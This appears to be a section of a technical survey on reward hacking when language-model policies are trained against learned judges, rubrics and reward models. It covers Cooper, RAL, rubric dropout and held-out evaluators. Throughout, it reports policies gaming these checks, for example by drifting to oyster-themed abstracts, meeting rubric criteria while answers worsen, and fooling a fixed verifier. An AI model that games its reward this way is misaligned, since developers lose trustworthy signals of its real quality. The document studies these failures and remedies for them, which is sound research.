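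Haiku saw only one generated abstract at a time, and an abstract about oysters is not suspicious by itself, so the reward didn't discourage the policy from writing more of them. A judge that trains on the policy's outputs can detect the repetition, because when nearly every generated abstract mentions oysters and few references do, the word makes them easy to tell apart. With RAL, the share of biomedical abstracts rose towards 100%. Their variety fell at first and then recovered to about its starting level.

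The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. RAL's judge was a different model, Qwen3-14B, and it gave single abstracts a graded score instead of choosing between two. Bou and colleagues also used Haiku to measure how many abstracts were biomedical, and their prompt for that task excluded environmental toxicology, but their prompt for Haiku as a judge didn't. A better judge prompt might have prevented this collapse, though probably not a collapse onto some narrow biomedical theme.

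### Satisfying the rubric without improving

A rubric gives a judge specific things to look for, which should make it less likely to reward a hotel review whatever the query. But a policy can learn to meet the listed criteria and neglect everything else. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet from cases where the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important.

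Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared responses from a policy trained on medical queries with those from the initial policy. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of queries when given the rubric, but preferred the initial policy on 78.4% without it. A strong judge supplied the rewards during training, so marking errors are unlikely to explain the difference. Policies can meet more of a rubric's criteria while their responses become less factually precise, relevant and concise.

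The judges without a rubric may have had their own biases, and their verdict does not prove that the initial policy gave better medical advice. Still, the result is another reason to be cautious about the HealthBench gains from *Rubrics as Rewards*, since a policy could likewise score higher on that test without giving better answers.

Adding up points makes the problem worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up for it with easier ones. On the nine-point boiling-water rubric, D scores 3 and a terse correct answer, "about 93 °C, because air pressure is lower", scores 8. Suppose someone adds six one-point criteria about presentation. A longer version of D that meets all six but keeps its false reason scores 9 out of 15, ahead of the terse answer, which still scores 8.

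One way to prevent this is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them. If the temperature, the cause and the absence of false claims form a single eight-point item, the longer D drops to 6 points and the terse answer keeps its 8. But a correct response then loses all eight points if the judge makes a mistake on any one criterion. If the judge is right 90% of the time on each of the three, and its mistakes are independent, a fully correct response gets the credit only 73% of the time.

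Another approach is to vary the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of them at each step, so the policy cannot tune its responses to one fixed list. This may discourage the policy from focusing on a few easy criteria, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* tries to repair such gaps before reinforcement learning starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the policy's errors as it trains.

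### Retraining the reward model alongside the policy

*Cooper* applies retraining to mathematics, where each problem has a known answer. Its reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the problem, the known answer and the policy's full response. It trained on about 59,000 responses that a rule and a prompted judge had marked the same way. On the mathematics questions in VerifyBench, it was 89.4% accurate, ahead of a 9-billion-parameter verifier at 84.2% and the rule-based Math-Verify at 79.9%.

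As a fixed reward, however, VerifyRM ruined both policies that trained on it. The table gives their average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (initial policy) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule (Math-Verify) | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, retrained (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper reports an average of 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed reward model, but the results on the five tests average 29.2%, so the collapse was worse than the reported average suggests. It began around step 120, when the reward jumped to nearly 1 and accuracy on MATH500, one of the five tests, started to fall.

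Cooper avoids this by updating VerifyRM after each update of the policy. For each problem it:

1. picks a response that Math-Verify accepts as correct;
2. has a language model rewrite that response so that it ends in a wrong answer;
3. confirms with Math-Verify that the new answer is wrong;
4. trains VerifyRM to score the first response above the second.

The method works because Math-Verify is strict. On VerifyBench's mathematics questions, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct, although it also rejected 204 correct responses. The responses it accepts are therefore good training examples, and VerifyRM can still recognise correct answers that Math-Verify would miss.

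VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed around 89.7% throughout the retraining, almost the same as the fixed version's 89.4%, even though one version improved the policies and the other made them much worse.

Cooper beat the rule alone by only half a point with each policy, so most of the gain over the initial policies was available without a reward model. Cooper also needs a rule that can identify correct answers, so it can't be used for essays or legal advice. Its wrong examples are correct responses rewritten to be wrong, not the odd texts that had fooled VerifyRM. If a policy has already switched to such texts, the rule finds no correct response to rewrite and Cooper skips the problem. This kind of retraining may therefore be able to stop an exploit only while it is still spreading.

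POLAR and the fixed verifiers of Su and colleagues and Ma and colleagues all improved their policies, so *Cooper*'s conclusion that reward hacking is a fundamental problem with fixed reward models is too strong as a general rule. Ma and colleagues' verifier reads only the extracted answer, which may have helped. Cooper's runs also used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), and a stronger one might have delayed the collapse.

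### Why a moving reward is unstable

A reward that changes with the policy can make the policy oscillate. Suppose that half of all physics teachers explain boiling with a diagram of forces and half with a comparison to a pressure cooker, and that both explanations are good. If the policy uses the diagram 80% of the time, an ideal discriminator gives the diagram a score of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or 0.38, and the pressure cooker 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71. The policy then shifts towards the pressure cooker, although the quality of the explanations hasn't changed. If it uses the pressure cooker 80% of the time before the discriminator is updated, the update swaps the scores and the policy shifts back.

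Bou and colleagues saw cycles in both of their experiments with abstracts. When the policy found a feature that fooled the judge, its reward rose and the judge's accuracy fell. The judge then learned to recognise the feature, its accuracy recovered and the reward fell. In the experiment with grant abstracts, the share of outside judges the policy fooled also rose and fell during training, though it always recovered.

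These cycles make the reward a poor measure of progress, because a falling reward may mean either that the policy has got worse or that the judge has got better. The cycles also mean that the final version of the policy may not be the best one, so developers need another way to choose which version to keep.

### Keeping old outputs and slowing the updates

A judge that trains only on the latest outputs may forget how to recognise earlier ones, which lets the policy return to an old trick. For the grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues therefore drew one-third of each judge update from a replay buffer, which held the policy's abstracts and their references from the last 500 batches. The judge's accuracy on old abstracts stayed high while its accuracy on new ones rose and fell. Replay seems to prevent forgetting, but it cannot prepare the judge for tricks that the policy has not tried yet.

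The best evidence that replay improves the policy comes from RARO, which lost about six points of accuracy on DeepMath without its buffer. Bou and colleagues did not run RAL's grant experiment without replay. A buffer with a limited window eventually drops its oldest outputs, and the policy could then reuse an old trick.

Bou and colleagues also slowed changes in the reward. They kept two copies of the judge, one that trained on new examples and one that scored the policy. After each update, the scoring copy's weights became 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the training copy's. At that rate, half of a change in the training copy's weights reaches the scoring copy after about 138 updates. This smooths out sudden swings, but it also gives the policy longer to exploit a weakness that the training copy has already corrected.

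RAL's update gate, which skips training when the judge is already very accurate, adds a further delay. Bou and colleagues used the gate, the replay buffer and the averaged copy together on the grant abstracts without testing them separately, so it is unclear which helped. The fooling rate still fluctuated with all three in place.

### Combining the reward with something harder to fool

A second source of reward can catch errors that the first one misses. VARL combines the two strictly, multiplying a verifier's output by a discriminator's, which limits reward hacking to responses that pass the verifier. If the verifier checks only final answers, D still passes.

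Yan, Wang and colleagues tried two remedies that do not need a verifier. The first was to combine BLEURT with another metric, either BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, or COMET. Both combinations ended the repetition. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of the translations, which is highest, at 11.55 bits, when all 3,003 are different. Entropy was 6.58 bits for the model trained on BLEURT alone and 11.55 bits for both combinations. Combining BLEURT with COMET also raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%.

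The second remedy was to keep training on the references token by token while also optimising BLEURT. When the token-level training made up 40% to 60% of the loss, the collapse disappeared and the learned metrics still improved. This is easy to apply wherever references exist, but it pulls the policy towards the exact wording of each reference. That may be harmless for translation, but when a query has many good answers, it would again penalise answers for differing from the reference, which a learned reward was supposed to avoid.

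### Checking with evaluators outside the training loop

None of these remedies guarantees that a rising reward reflects better responses, so developers also need evaluators that the policy doesn't train against. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to unfamiliar queries every 20 steps. The developers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

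*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that the second judge is not ground truth, and it helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first judge's. In the translation experiments, metrics built on the same language model tended to rise and fall together. BLEURT and BERTScore, which both use BERT, had a correlation of 0.82 for translations out of English, even though BLEURT failed there. A developer who had checked BLEURT only against a similar metric might have noticed the problem later, or not at all. The evaluator also needs to look for faults the reward's criteria don't cover, since the judges in the medical experiment detected a decline only when they judged without the rubric.

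An outside evaluator becomes less independent the more its scores influence training. If a developer uses a held-out judge to pick the best of 50 versions of a policy, the choice also favours versions that the judge happens to overrate. Selecting this way applies much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, but a final check by people or by an evaluator not yet used can show how much of the apparent improvement remains.
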